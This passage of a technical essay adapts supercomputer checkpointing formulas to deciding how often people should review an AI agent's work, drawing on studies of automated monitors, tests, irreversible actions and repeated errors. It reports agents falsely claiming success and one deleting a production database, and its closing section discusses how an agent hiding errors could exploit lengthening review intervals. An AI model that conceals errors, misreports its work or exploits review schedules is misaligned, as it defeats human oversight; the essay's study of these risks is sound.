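If the first review does find an error, the chance that the task is hard jumps to 95% and the next gap falls to 56 minutes. So the gaps should lengthen during a successful run even though the hazard rate within each task is constant. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether Hamilton's falling rate is real or comes from a mixture of tasks, as long as the reviewer shortens the gaps again after an error. (These gaps ignore one advantage of an early review, which is that the reviewer finds out sooner what kind of task it is.)

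A reviewer who has no such list of task types can update μ directly. Treat the initial guess as if it were one error observed in that many hours of work. After t more hours of reviewed work and n errors, the new estimate is

μ = (initial guess + t)/(1 + n)

If the initial estimate is 16 hours between errors, eight hours of work without an error raises it to 24, and an error two hours later lowers it to 13. If each review takes 15 minutes, the gap between reviews goes from 2 hours to 2.4 and then to 1.8. A team that trusts its initial estimate more can count it as two errors in 32 hours or three in 48, so that the estimate changes more slowly.

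For computers whose failure rate is unknown, Bautista-Gomez and colleagues suggest the cruder method of halving the estimate of μ if a crash comes before the first save and doubling it after a few intervals without a crash.

They also describe a rule that needs no estimate of μ. The program keeps adjusting its interval so that saves and redone work take equal time, as they do at the best interval. A team whose agent redoes every failed stretch in full can apply the same rule to reviews. If it has kept a fixed interval for a while, it can correct the interval in one step:

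new interval = old interval × √(review time/redone time)

For example, suppose a team reviews every 2 hours and has spent 3 hours on reviews, counting only the fixed part of each, and 6 hours redoing work. The new interval is 2 × √(3/6), or about 1.4 hours.

This rule assumes a constant hazard rate. If the rate falls and each review restarts it, redone work at the best interval should take 1/κ times as long as reviews. In the example with a shape of 0.6, equalising the two would shorten the gaps from 1.9 hours to 1.4 but add less than one percentage point to the overhead. Random variation is a bigger problem. The 6 hours of redone work in the team's example come from only three errors, so chance could easily shift the new interval by 30% either way. Totals from many similar tasks give a much better estimate than those from one.

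All of these methods fail in the same way if the reviewer misses errors. A review that misses an error looks clean, so the gap before the next review grows, and that review has more work to cover and may miss even more. A team can prevent this by setting a maximum interval and occasionally planting an error to check that the reviewer still finds it.

### An automatic monitor that changes its own interval

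*Cadence* reports the best test of adaptive intervals so far. It first compared fixed intervals of 3, 5, 9 and 15 steps, and found that frequent inspections helped on tasks the agent had failed on its own but weren't needed on tasks it had solved without help. The agent still solved at least 88% of those at every interval, and the longest interval used a third fewer tokens than the shortest.

A monitor can't use the two groups to choose an interval in advance, because they depend on how the run without a monitor ended. The *Cadence* monitor therefore judges the agent's recent work during the run, starting at step 5. If the agent is on track or has made only small mistakes, the monitor gives advice and lengthens the interval before the next inspection by two steps, up to a maximum of 20. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, the monitor discards the agent's proposed step, has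 the agent try again, and returns to an interval of 5. A run with no serious trouble is inspected at steps 5, 12, 21, 32 and 45.

The main experiment used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the monitor. The table also includes versions with a fixed interval and versions that could only give advice.

| What the monitor can do | Interval | Tasks solved | Inspections per task |
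|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 17.0% | – |
| Advise only | 5 steps | 34.0% | 10.1 |
| Advise only | Adaptive | 35.0% | 6.8 |
| Advise or discard a step | 3 steps | 45.7% | 12.5 |
| Advise or discard a step | 5 steps | 42.0% | 8.0 |
| Advise or discard a step | 7 steps | 33.3% | 5.1 |
| Advise or discard a step | Adaptive | 42.3% | 5.9 |

The adaptive interval led to almost the same number of solved tasks as a fixed interval of 5, with about 30% fewer inspections. A fixed interval of 3 required twice as many inspections as the adaptive one and led to slightly more solved tasks, though that difference could be chance. Most of the improvement over a monitor that only advises came from being able to discard a step.

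With a similar number of inspections, the adaptive interval solved 9 percentage points more tasks than a fixed interval of 7. Part of that gain comes from starting sooner. When the adaptive version also started at 7 steps, it solved 36.0%, only 2.7 points more than the fixed version. Lengthening the interval too quickly also lowered success, from 42.3% when the monitor added two steps after each good inspection to 37.0% when it added four and 34.0% when it added six.

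On a second agent system, Moatless, the adaptive monitor raised the success rate from 24.0% to 39.7%. A rival monitor that looks for fixed patterns of bad behaviour reached 35.3%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Better timing would have prevented few of the remaining failures. Of 284 failed runs across both systems, 23 ended before the first inspection. In 141, the monitor misunderstood the problem or gave bad advice, and in 112 the agent accepted good advice but didn't carry it out fully.

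Stronger agents gained less from the adaptive monitor. GPT-5-mini solved 48.3% of the tasks alone and 53.0% with the monitor. It finished in about half as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the monitor had fewer chances to help.

A person can't copy these numbers. The monitor inspects a run about six times within 46 steps, using a few model calls, and it never sends the agent back to an earlier state. A human reviewer might see a task of that length once. On longer work, human reviewers can still follow the same pattern by starting with a short gap, lengthening it a little after each good review, and returning to the short gap after a serious error. With so few reviews per task, they would learn more by carrying the estimate over to the next similar task than by starting again each time.

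## Automated checks between human reviews

Test suites, type checkers (programs that look for mismatched kinds of data in code before it runs) and models that review code can, like the *Cadence* monitor, inspect an agent's work with far less effort than a person needs. They all miss errors that a person would find, so they can't replace human reviews, but they can change how far apart those reviews should be.

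### Finding errors sooner

On a supercomputer, checking data can take much less time than saving it. The program can then check several times between saves, so it finds errors earlier and has less work to redo. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues work through the case of three checks per save, and Benoit and colleagues solve the problem for any number of checks. For an agent, the human review takes the place of the save because it is the only point the work can return to.

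Divide the W hours between two human reviews into n equal parts. Each part ends in a cheap check that takes v hours, and a human review that takes H hours follows the last one. Suppose for now that the cheap checks catch every error, but that the agent always has to go back to the last human review. An error in the first part then costs W/n hours of work, one in the second part 2W/n, and one in the last part all W hours. Each part is equally likely to contain the error, so the average loss is (n + 1)W/(2n), and

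overhead = (nv + H)/W + (n + 1)W/(2nμ)

As before, the two terms are equal at the best W, which gives

W = √(2nμ(nv + H)/(n + 1)) and overhead = √(2(n + 1)(nv + H)/(nμ))

The part that depends on n is (n + 1)(nv + H)/n, which expands to H + v + nv + H/n. As in Young's formula, the sum of the last two terms is smallest when they are equal, at n = √(H/v). The overhead is then √(2/μ) · (√H + √v).

With 15-minute human reviews, 1-minute checks and an error every 16 hours, the best n is about four, which puts checks 43 minutes apart and human reviews 2.8 hours apart. The overhead falls from 25% to 22%. In this pattern, a check isn't worth running if it takes more than a sixth as long as a human review.

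Even automated checks that took no time would lower the overhead only from 2√(H/μ) to √(2H/μ), a 29% reduction. The lower value is Young's formula for crashes. With constant checking, a silent error is as visible as a crash, but the agent still loses half an interval of work on average.

The computing examples show similarly modest gains. Benoit and colleagues give an example with both crashes and silent errors, in which a save takes 20 times as long as a check. Running three checks per save instead of one reduces the overhead from 56% to 51%. Aupy and colleagues calculated that waste falls until the number of checks reaches its best value, then rises only slowly, so running a few too many does little harm.

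### Keeping the work that passes

This pattern suits supercomputers better than agents. If a quick automated check caught every error, human review would be unnecessary. The agent can also save a copy of its files each time the checks pass and restore that copy the next time they fail. The copy may still contain a misreading of the task, which the checks wouldn't have caught, but the reviewer can look for it later.

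Let c be the share of errors that the cheap checks can catch. They run every w hours, and an error of this kind costs w hours of work. The other errors last until the next human review and cost W hours:

overhead = v/w + cw/μ + H/W + (1 − c)W/μ

The first two terms contain only w and the last two only W, so each interval has its own square-root formula:

w = √(μv/c) and W = √(μH/(1 − c))

overhead = 2√(cv/μ) + 2√((1 − c)H/μ)

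The interval between human reviews depends only on the errors automated checks miss. If these checks catch three quarters of all errors, the human interval doubles and the overhead from human review halves. Treating caught and missed errors separately is an approximation because it ignores intervals that contain both, but such intervals are uncommon when errors are rare.

The table uses the same example as before. The human part includes both the reviews and the work redone because of them.

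| Share caught by cheap checks | Cheap check every | Human review every | Human part of overhead | Total overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no checks) | – | 2.0 hours | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| One third | 54 minutes | 2.4 hours | 20.4% | 24.1% |
| Half | 44 minutes | 2.8 hours | 17.7% | 22.2% |
| Three quarters | 36 minutes | 4.0 hours | 12.5% | 18.1% |
| Nine tenths | 33 minutes | 6.3 hours | 7.9% | 14.0% |

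An automated check that catches a third of errors reduces total time only if it takes less than a tenth as long as a human review. One that catches three quarters can take up to a third as long. The reviewer may spend less time even when the total hardly changes, because automated checks don't need a person. The checks don't shorten the time it takes to read the work unless the reviewer skips what they cover.

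### Multi-level checkpointing

Large computers use a similar scheme, called multi-level checkpointing. The program saves often to fast memory and less often to remote disks. After a brief memory error, it can go back to the fast copy. A server failure destroys the fast copy, so the program has to return to the last copy on disk.

Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Optimal Multi-Level Checkpointing*, showed that the lowest overhead with two levels is approximately

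√(2λ₁C₁) + √(2λ₂C₂)

where λ is the rate of each kind of fault and C the time to save at that level. This is Young's overhead for each kind of fault, added together. The formula for two levels of review has the same form, but each term is √2 times as large because a silent error loses a whole interval. An error that only a person can catch resembles a server failure, since every copy made after it is bad even if the tests passed.

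In a case with 20-second fast saves, 50-second slow saves, a small fault every hour and a large one every six hours, the formula gave 3.87 fast saves per slow save and an overhead of 17.4%. A more exact numerical method had given 3.83 and 18.8%.

The sum extends to any number of levels. Suppose a 5-second type checker catches 20% of an agent's errors, a 3-minute test suite catches another 40% and a person catches the rest. If human reviews take 15 minutes and the agent makes an error every 16 hours, the type checker should run every 20 minutes and the tests every 85 minutes, and the person should review the work every 3.2 hours. The total overhead is 24%, compared with 25% without automation, but the person does 37% fewer scheduled reviews.

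*Optimal resilience patterns to cope with fail-stop and silent errors* (Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues, 2017) describes a setup even closer to reviewing an agent, because it combines fast copies in memory with checks that may miss errors.

Both levels of the formula assume that the two kinds of fault are independent. In an agent's work, one misunderstanding can cause both a failed test and a flaw that no test covers, and returning to the last copy that passed may preserve the misunderstanding. If the agent had to go back to the last human review after every failed test, checks that take no time and catch three quarters of errors would reduce the overhead by 21% instead of 50%, and the real reduction is probably between the two.

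### How many errors reviewing models catch

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement of AI reviewers in *CR-Bench-v2*. They traced bugs reported in open-source Python projects back to the pull requests that introduced them. They then asked AI reviewers to examine 174 of those pull requests and counted how often a comment identified the known bug.

The two best systems, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, found 33.7% and 33.0% of the bugs after criticising and revising their own reviews. Both found more of the severe bugs, 46% to 49%. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, found 8.1% of the bugs, although 78% of its comments were useful in some way. A team that judged it by the quality of its comments would badly overestimate how many bugs it catches.

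A third may be too low for an agent's errors in general. Each bug had already got past whoever checked the original change, so the easy ones were probably gone. Stronger models are now available. But Pereira and colleagues used a model to remove bugs that couldn't be inferred from the code, which left bugs that were easier to find on average. Language models also judged the comments, and the one tested against human developers agreed with the majority of them on 72% of a sample.

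If the figure is about right, adding such a reviewer allows 22% more time between human reviews. That saves people useful time, but three-quarters coverage would double the interval.

### Work that passes tests and fails review

Tests leave many problems for people to find. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems with automated tests.

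The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. This figure allows for their strictness, because they also rejected 32% of the human-written changes that their projects had accepted. Some of the AI changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and could not respond to comments.

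The share of bad work that tests catch depends on how often the agent passes them. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60 of 100 tasks and maintainers would accept half of the passing results. The tests catch 40 of the 70 unacceptable results, or 57%. If the agent passes on 90 tasks and maintainers would still accept half, the tests catch only 10 of 55, or 18%. So an agent can get better at passing tests without much change in how often a person needs to review its work.

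Horizons give another estimate of the share of errors that tests catch. *Are LLMs not getting better?* notes that the 50% horizon in METR's analysis drops from 50 minutes to 8 when the work has to satisfy a maintainer as well as the tests. If errors occur at a constant rate during a task, these horizons correspond to a μ of 72 minutes and 12 minutes, which would mean that tests catch only about 16% of what maintainers object to. But a maintainer's objection to style rarely spoils the work that follows, so 16% probably understates the share of harmful errors that tests catch.

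The distinction also affects the μ of 39 hours calculated from METR's longest horizon. METR measured that horizon with automatic scoring, so it mostly reflects errors that tests can catch. If the agent already runs equally good tests and repairs what they find, the interval between human reviews depends on the rate of the remaining errors, which the horizon doesn't measure.

Stricter tests can close part of the gap. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the SWE-ABS project strengthened the tests for the same benchmark and rejected 2,184 (20%) of the 11,041 solutions that had previously passed.

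Records from ordinary projects are harder to interpret. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) identified 14 reasons why AI agents' fixes were rejected. According to *VeeReview*'s (2026) summary of the results, projects rejected 46% of the fixes, and failed automated checks explained only 6.9% of a sample of unmerged ones. The most common reason was inactivity, at 17.3%. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found visible technical failures, including test failures and reviewers' reports that the code didn't work, in 36% of 353 rejections. These figures don't measure coverage, because agents may have fixed many test failures before submitting their work, and many rejections had nothing to do with errors.

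Approval rates also depend on local habits. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared pull requests reviewed by the same maintainers and found that someone other than the author approved 35% of agents' pull requests and 53% of people's. In one project, the rates were 11% and 72%. In another, people's pull requests had the lower rate, at 10%, because people usually merged their own without waiting for approval.

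### Blind spots that agent and checker share

An automated check has to catch the errors that the agent under review makes. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that generated tests can repeat the mistaken assumptions of the code they test. If an agent misreads "within 30 days" as "after 30 days" and then writes both the code and the tests, the tests will pass.

Suppose a team believes its tests catch 75% of errors, but they catch only 40% of the agent's real errors. In the running example, the team reviews every 4 hours and expects the human part of the overhead to be 12.5%. It is actually 21.3%, compared with 19.4% at the best interval for the true coverage. As with a wrong μ, the mistake distorts the team's estimate of the overhead more than it increases the overhead itself. A team can avoid this mistake by running the checks on errors that people have found in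 the agent's past work, rather than on invented bugs.

Adding a second checker helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. Two models that each catch a third of errors would together catch 56% if their misses were independent, but only a third if they missed the same errors.

Running the same check again may not help either. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues rank imperfect checks by r/(2 − r), where r is recall, divided by the time the check takes. By that rule, a 1-minute check with a recall of one third ranks above a 3-minute check with a recall of one half. But the rule assumes, like the recall formula for people, that the next check may catch an error the last one missed. This may be true of a model whose comments vary from run to run, but a test suite that doesn't cover a feature will miss errors in it every time. The two-level formula uses a fixed share c for this reason.

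Tests that pass can also make the reviewer less careful. Jarmak points out that a passing result may speed up approval even when the tests don't cover the risk. With human recall r, the best interval between human reviews becomes √(rμH/(1 − c)). If automation catches three quarters of errors but the reviewer's recall on the rest drops to a quarter, the human interval and the human part of the overhead are the same as without automation.

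### False alarms from automated checks

Tests sometimes reject correct work. One cause, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, is that developers often write tests to confirm a particular change, so a different but valid solution can fail. The SWE-ABS developers found this kind of problem in new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks, and revised or removed them before reporting their results. In METR's much smaller check, the original tests had rejected valid work on one of 27 problems.

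Loosening a suspect test and rerunning it on the solutions it rejected can show whether the test was too strict. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) uses this method, but notes that any weaker test lets more solutions through, so the experiment needs a control.

When the agent can return to the last copy that passed, a false alarm wastes only a short stretch of work. If checks wrongly fail 4% of good stretches and the agent redoes each one, the overhead rises by about 4 percentage points, however far apart the checks are. In the three-quarters example, that would raise the machine's part of the overhead from 5.6% to about 9.6%. An overly strict test may also reject every correct attempt, and the agent could then redo the work forever. After the same test has failed twice, a person should look at the test as well as the work.

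Calling a person for every alarm can overload the reviewer. Jarmak calculates that a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions. Jarmak also describes an experiment by Kale and colleagues (2025) on covert misbehaviour. Sending selected cases to people raised the detection rate by about 15% compared with having people oversee everything, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. For routine work, a team could keep its scheduled reviews and add an early one when an automated check finds something the agent can't resolve.

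## Errors that cannot be undone and errors that repeat

The checkpoint formulas assume that returning to a saved state removes the effects of an error, and that the work can succeed on another attempt. Both assumptions usually hold for a crashed simulation. But returning to a saved state doesn't undo an email or payment that an agent has already sent, and trying again doesn't help when the agent has misunderstood its instructions.

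### Output that has left the system

Rolling back a program restores its memory, but it can't undo a printed page or return banknotes to a cash machine. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues call this the output commit problem in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*. Before a program sends output to the outside world, it has to make sure that it can recover the state from which it sends that output. The simplest way is to save the state before sending. After a crash, the program can then resume from a point consistent with the output it has already sent.

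Saving first works for the failures the survey covers, in which a program runs correctly until it crashes. It doesn't protect against an agent's silent errors, so a person also has to judge the work before it goes out.

How much a team can repair afterwards depends on the action. It can send a correction to an email, but the recipients may already have acted on the original. If a colleague or another agent has built on wrong figures, the team has to undo that work too, which computer scientists call rollback propagation. A refund can reverse a payment if the recipient cooperates. Jarmak describes the general method of planning a compensating action for every step that can't be rolled back. The team can restore deleted data only if a backup survives. In one incident Jarmak discusses, an agent deleted a production database and could reach the backups by the same path.

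Redoing work can also cause harm. If an agent pays a supplier and that stretch of work then fails review, redoing all of it may pay the supplier twice. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) examined runs in which agents mishandled a faulty request, for example by sending it again after it had already taken effect. In about half of these runs, the app rejected the repeat. Duplicate effects caused most of the task failures that resulted from the mishandling. The usual protection is to give each operation an identifier that stays the same in every attempt, so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat.

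Errors that are hard to reverse seem to be rare in programming. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what an agent had done. Of these, 90.5% led only to lost effort or trust, 8.4% did easily reversed damage, and 11 episodes (0.07%) did damage that was hard to reverse. Five of those 11 episodes affected systems outside the project.

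These figures probably understate the risk in other work. Programmers keep old versions of their files, but most office work has no similar way to undo a sent message. The study also counts only errors that a developer noticed and mentioned. A language model graded the severity, and it agreed with human experts on 64% of a test sample. Errors this rare can still matter. If each of the 11 episodes had taken 1,000 hours to repair, they would have added about 40 minutes to the average repair time per episode.

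### Harm that grows until someone finds it

Some errors do more damage the longer they last. A wrong price in an online shop loses money on every sale until someone corrects it. As before, V is the price of a review and a the price of an hour of agent work. Let d be the harm that an error does per hour of work until a reviewer finds it. The agent has to redo the whole interval, but the harm starts only when the error happens, halfway through on average. Each hour of useful work then costs

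a + V/W + aW/μ + dW/(2μ)

and the best interval is

W = √(μV/(a + d/2))

The table uses a $25 review, agent work at $17.60 an hour and an error every 39 hours.

| Harm per hour of work | Best interval | Reviews, redone work and harm, per useful hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 hours | $6.70 |
| $10 | 6.6 hours | $7.60 |
| $100 | 3.8 hours | $13.20 |
| $1,000 | 1.4 hours | $36.40 |

A team that ignored harm of $100 an hour and kept the 7.4-hour interval would pay $16.30 instead of $13.20. If the harm were $1,000 an hour, it would pay $102 instead of $36.

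Since W is measured in hours of human work, d must be the harm per hour of human work. If an agent works five times as fast as a person and the wrong price loses $500 per clock hour, d is $100. The formula leaves out the harm that continues overnight and while the agent waits for a reviewer. If each review catches a fraction r of the errors present (its recall), an error lasts (1/r − ½)W hours on average, so errors do three times as much harm on average with a reviewer who catches half of them as with one who catches them all.

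### Reviews before the action

Other errors do all their harm at once. If an agent sends confidential files to the wrong customer and causes $5,000 in damage, finding out an hour later is little better than finding out the next day. With one such error every 39 hours of work, the harm averages $128 per hour, whatever the review interval. To prevent this harm, the review has to come before the action.

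The value of that review depends on how likely the action is to be wrong. If the agent has worked for two hours since the last review and μ is 39 hours, the new work has a 5% chance of containing an error. A $25 review by someone who catches every error pays for itself if a wrong action would do more than $500 of harm. If the reviewer catches only 80% of errors, the threshold rises to $625. For a $100,000 payment, a reviewer with 80% recall still leaves an expected loss of $1,000. A second, independent reviewer with the same recall would cut that to $200, which is well worth another $25. Recall matters more here than in periodic reviews because a later review can't prevent the harm.

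A team can often avoid the extra review by delaying the action. The agent can put its emails in an outbox, and the reviewer releases them at the next scheduled review. Deleted files can go to a folder that keeps them for several review intervals, in case the first review misses the mistake. Both methods keep the action reversible for a while, but they also delay it.

When a person must approve an action, Jarmak recommends showing them the exact action, its target, the evidence behind it and the expected side effects. A reviewer asked only whether the agent may continue can't tell what they are approving. One approval can cover a fixed sequence of related steps, such as updating one service to one version, so that people don't start approving requests out of habit. Deletions and changes to access rights each need their own approval.

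### A task with both kinds of review

Suppose an agent reorganises a small company's supplier accounts, a job that takes 15 hours. After 4 hours it emails the suppliers, after 5 hours it pays them, and at the end it deletes the old database. A review takes 15 minutes and the agent makes an error every 16 hours, so the best interval between reviews is 2 hours.

The reviews before the three actions divide the task into stretches of 4, 1 and 10 hours, and the formula then determines whether to divide these further. A stretch should have one extra review if it is longer than √(2μV), or 2.8 hours, and two if it is longer than √(6μV), or 4.9 hours. By the same reasoning, the 10-hour stretch should have four. This makes eight reviews in total, after 2, 4, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 hours.

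| Schedule | Average total time | Chance that the first emails are wrong | Chance that the first payments are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight equally spaced reviews | 19.1 hours | 1.6% | 7.5% |
| Only before the three actions | 25.9 hours | 0% | 0% |
| Both combined | 19.2 hours | 0% | 0% |

The combined schedule takes only about four minutes longer than equal spacing, because a review before an action also counts as a periodic one. If a wrong batch of payments would cost $20,000, the combined schedule saves an expected $1,500.

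The zeros depend on the reviewer catching every error. If each review catches only 80% of the errors present, and old errors are still visible at later reviews, the chance of wrong payments is about 2% under the combined schedule and 10% under equal spacing. If a later review finds an error from the first four hours, the team can restore the files, but it also has to write to the suppliers and perhaps recover some money.

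### When a second attempt repeats the error

A crash is usually an accident, so running the same calculation again will probably work. An agent that has chosen a bad method may well choose it again. Suppose a redo reproduces the error with probability q. The agent then loses one interval of work for the original error, another with probability q, another with probability q², and so on, which adds up to W/(1 − q). The overhead is

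V/W + W/((1 − q)μ)

and the best interval is W = √((1 − q)μV). This has the same form as the formula for missed errors, so a redo that fails half the time costs as much as a reviewer who misses half of all errors.

| Chance that a redo fails again | Best interval | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 hours | 25% |
| 30% | 1.7 hours | 30% |
| 50% | 1.4 hours | 35% |
| 70% | 1.1 hours | 46% |
| 90% | 0.6 hours | 79% |

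Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement of q for software in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*. They gave GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, six attempts at each of 75 real bugs in Python projects. It failed in 181 attempts (40%). Starting again from the original files with the same instructions fixed 29.8% of those failures, so q was about 70%.

Errors repeated even more often in *FC-SWE* (2026), where a second independent attempt solved only 14% to 19% of failed software tasks. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests models on aircraft emergency procedures, 56% to 88% of failed items failed again in at least one of two other runs. If the two runs were independent, q would be between 34% and 66%.

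These values are probably too high for most reviews. They come from difficult benchmarks, and some of the tasks may have been beyond the model, in which case no redo could succeed. A slip in routine work should repeat less often. A team can measure its own q as the share of redone stretches that fail their next review.

Individual errors also differ widely from the average. Ye and colleagues retried each failure five times, once without notes and four times with different notes on what had gone wrong. Of the 181 failures, 63 failed again on all five retries and 17 were fixed every time. If all had been equally easy to fix, only about 19 would have failed all five. Similarly, in the repeated runs in METR's data, most tasks either always succeeded or always failed. For an error that always recurs, 1/(1 − q) is infinite, and the agent would redo the stretch for ever.

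So somebody has to decide when to stop retrying and correct the agent instead. Suppose a correction takes D hours and always works. Trying a plain redo first saves the correction with probability 1 − q, but wastes another interval with probability q. It is worthwhile if

(1 − q)D > qW

If the interval is 2 hours and q is 70%, the reviewer should correct the agent at once unless the correction would take more than 4 hours 40 minutes. If q is 30%, the limit is 51 minutes. If an hour of agent work costs a tenth as much as an hour of the reviewer's time, both limits are a tenth as long, and plain retries make sense much more often.

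Using a different model for the second attempt helps only if it makes different mistakes. In *Taxi* (2026), four models judged the same 2,737 possible security flaws, and all four were wrong on 574 of them, compared with about 120 if their errors had been independent. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found that on 7 of 50 coding tasks, at least three of four models presented a wrong fix as correct. On such tasks, repeated runs by the same model tended to produce nearly the same wrong fix, so agreement between attempts is weak evidence that the work is right.

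### Whether correction helps

Telling an agent that it failed does little to help it succeed on a retry. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, notes on the failed attempt raised the success rate of retries by 5.5 to 9.9 percentage points, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In *FC-SWE*, feedback made retries slightly less successful for two models and helped only a model trained to use it.

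Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested repeated errors in *LongPuzzleBench*. In one of their puzzle games, a careless move can make the board unsolvable without warning. After each failure, they restored a solvable board and let GPT-5.6 models try again, with or without a record of the first attempt. In the main test, 79% of retries ended in exactly the same dead end, and the record made no difference. When an agent wrote its own summary of the failure, it always blamed missed clicks or missing information, never the shortage of free holes that had caused it.

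*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small language models often repeat a tool call that has just failed, because having the failed call in their context makes them more likely to generate the same text again. The usual remedy is a rollback, which deletes the failed attempt and restarts from a clean context. Young had no reason to consider this advantage of the checkpoint method.

A reviewer may help an agent more by showing it a good result than by only rejecting a bad one. *RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that control simulated robots. One successful demonstration raised GPT-6 Astra's score on five tasks from 53.5% to 73.0%. Retrying also raised the agent's success rate on parts of tasks, from 34% on the first try to 50% after five or more.

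In real programming sessions, agents rarely fixed their own misunderstandings. Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 9% of episodes. Of those resolutions, 91% came after the developer objected and 3% came from the agent alone. After a session with a misunderstanding, the next session also had one in 52% of cases, compared with 34% after a session without one. Difficult projects could explain part of that gap. Automatic corrections can also fail, and *Wink* (2026) found that the most common reason, at 37% of failures, was that the coding agent ignored the correction.

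### Why misunderstandings call for an early review

An agent that misreads its instructions is wrong from the start, so the hazard rate isn't constant. Everything it does before the first review is wasted, and a redo with the same instructions will probably waste it again. Let m be the chance that the agent has misunderstood the task. If the number of reviews is fixed and the first review clears up any misunderstanding, that review should come earlier than the usual gap W by mμ/2:

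first gap = W − mμ/2

Suppose an agent makes an error every 16 hours and a person usually reviews its work every 2 hours. If there is a 10% chance that the agent misunderstood the task, the first review should come after 1.2 hours instead of 2. At 25%, the time before the first review shrinks to zero, so the person should check the agent's plan before any work starts.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how fast a clarification loses its value. They removed a piece of information from the instructions for 84 tasks and supplied it at a set point during the run. The effect was strongest on a benchmark of short tasks that use online tools. When the missing information concerned the goal, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was 40% without clarification and 80% with full instructions from the start.

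| When the agent learned the goal | At least one success in three attempts |
|---|---|
| 10% of the way through | 78% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 70% | 39% |

Missing input data, such as which file to use, mattered less early on, and supplying it halfway through still helped slightly. Gulati and colleagues attribute the difference to the share of actions that already depend on the missing information. If that share is C(t) at time t and nobody can undo those actions, a clarification is worth at most 1 − C(t) times its value at the start.

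The agents in this experiment carried on from where they were. A reviewer who can send the agent back to the start should recover more of the success rate, but would lose all the work done so far. The tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% of the way through meant the first or second action. The result supports checking the goal almost immediately, but it is weaker evidence about whether the first review of a 40-hour task should come after one hour or three.

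Waiting for the agent to ask may not be enough. In a separate test with 300 sessions, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash never did. Newer models may ask sooner.

Checking only the plan also has a limit, because people don't always know what they want until they see some work. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes users who asked an agent to buy toothpaste and mentioned a brand only after watching it choose the wrong one. One participant in the study by Zhou and colleagues said that an earlier stop would have been a chance to clarify their intentions. For a long task, a quick check of the plan and a first review soon after the agent produces something visible would cover both cases.

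### Errors that an agent hides

The formulas assume that errors are accidental. In that case recall, the share of errors a review catches, depends on the reviewer and the kind of work, and a team can measure it by planting known errors. If an agent deliberately hid what it had done, recall would also depend on the agent, including what it knew about when reviews happen and where reviewers look. Planted errors would then give too high an estimate, because the agent would have no reason to hide them.

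The formula doesn't account for an agent that hides its errors. Entering a lower recall doesn't solve the problem, because the formula assumes that recall stays the same when the schedule changes, and an agent could adapt to the new schedule. Intervals that lengthen after each clean review would be especially unsafe, because the agent that hid its errors best would get the fewest reviews. The computing literature is little help. Elnozahy and colleagues exclude Byzantine failures, in which a faulty part may behave in any way, including sending misleading messages to other parts.

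Agents often report their own work inaccurately, but this alone doesn't show an intention to deceive. Tang and colleagues found such reports in 23% of episodes, and that share was growing. The agents that Sharma and colleagues tested wrongly claimed success on 24% to 39% of the parts of tasks they attempted. A reviewer who relies on the agent's summary will miss such errors whether or not they were deliberate, so recall estimates should come from reviews of the files themselves.

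### Safety limits on top of the formula

The formula doesn't account for irreversible harm or concealment, so a team shouldn't rely on it alone to decide when to check an agent. It gives a baseline schedule that minimizes the time spent on review and rework when errors are accidental and the agent can undo them. The team then adds limits for everything else, such as a maximum time without review, a list of actions that always need approval, and a maximum number of retries.

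The formula also gives the overhead that each limit adds, which is often small because total overhead changes little near its minimum. In the running example, requiring a review after at most one hour of an agent's work raises the overhead from 25% to 31%. A team that worries about hidden errors may find that increase acceptable, although the figure doesn't measure how many such errors the extra reviews would catch.

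This defence is weaker when nearly every step is irreversible, because the limits then determine almost all the reviews, leaving few to schedule with the formula. It also doesn't justify giving an agent access to anything whose loss would be unacceptable. Jarmak's rule for backups is that no credential the agent can reach should be able to delete or overwrite them. This protects the backups however often the work is reviewed, even if the reviewer misses the error.
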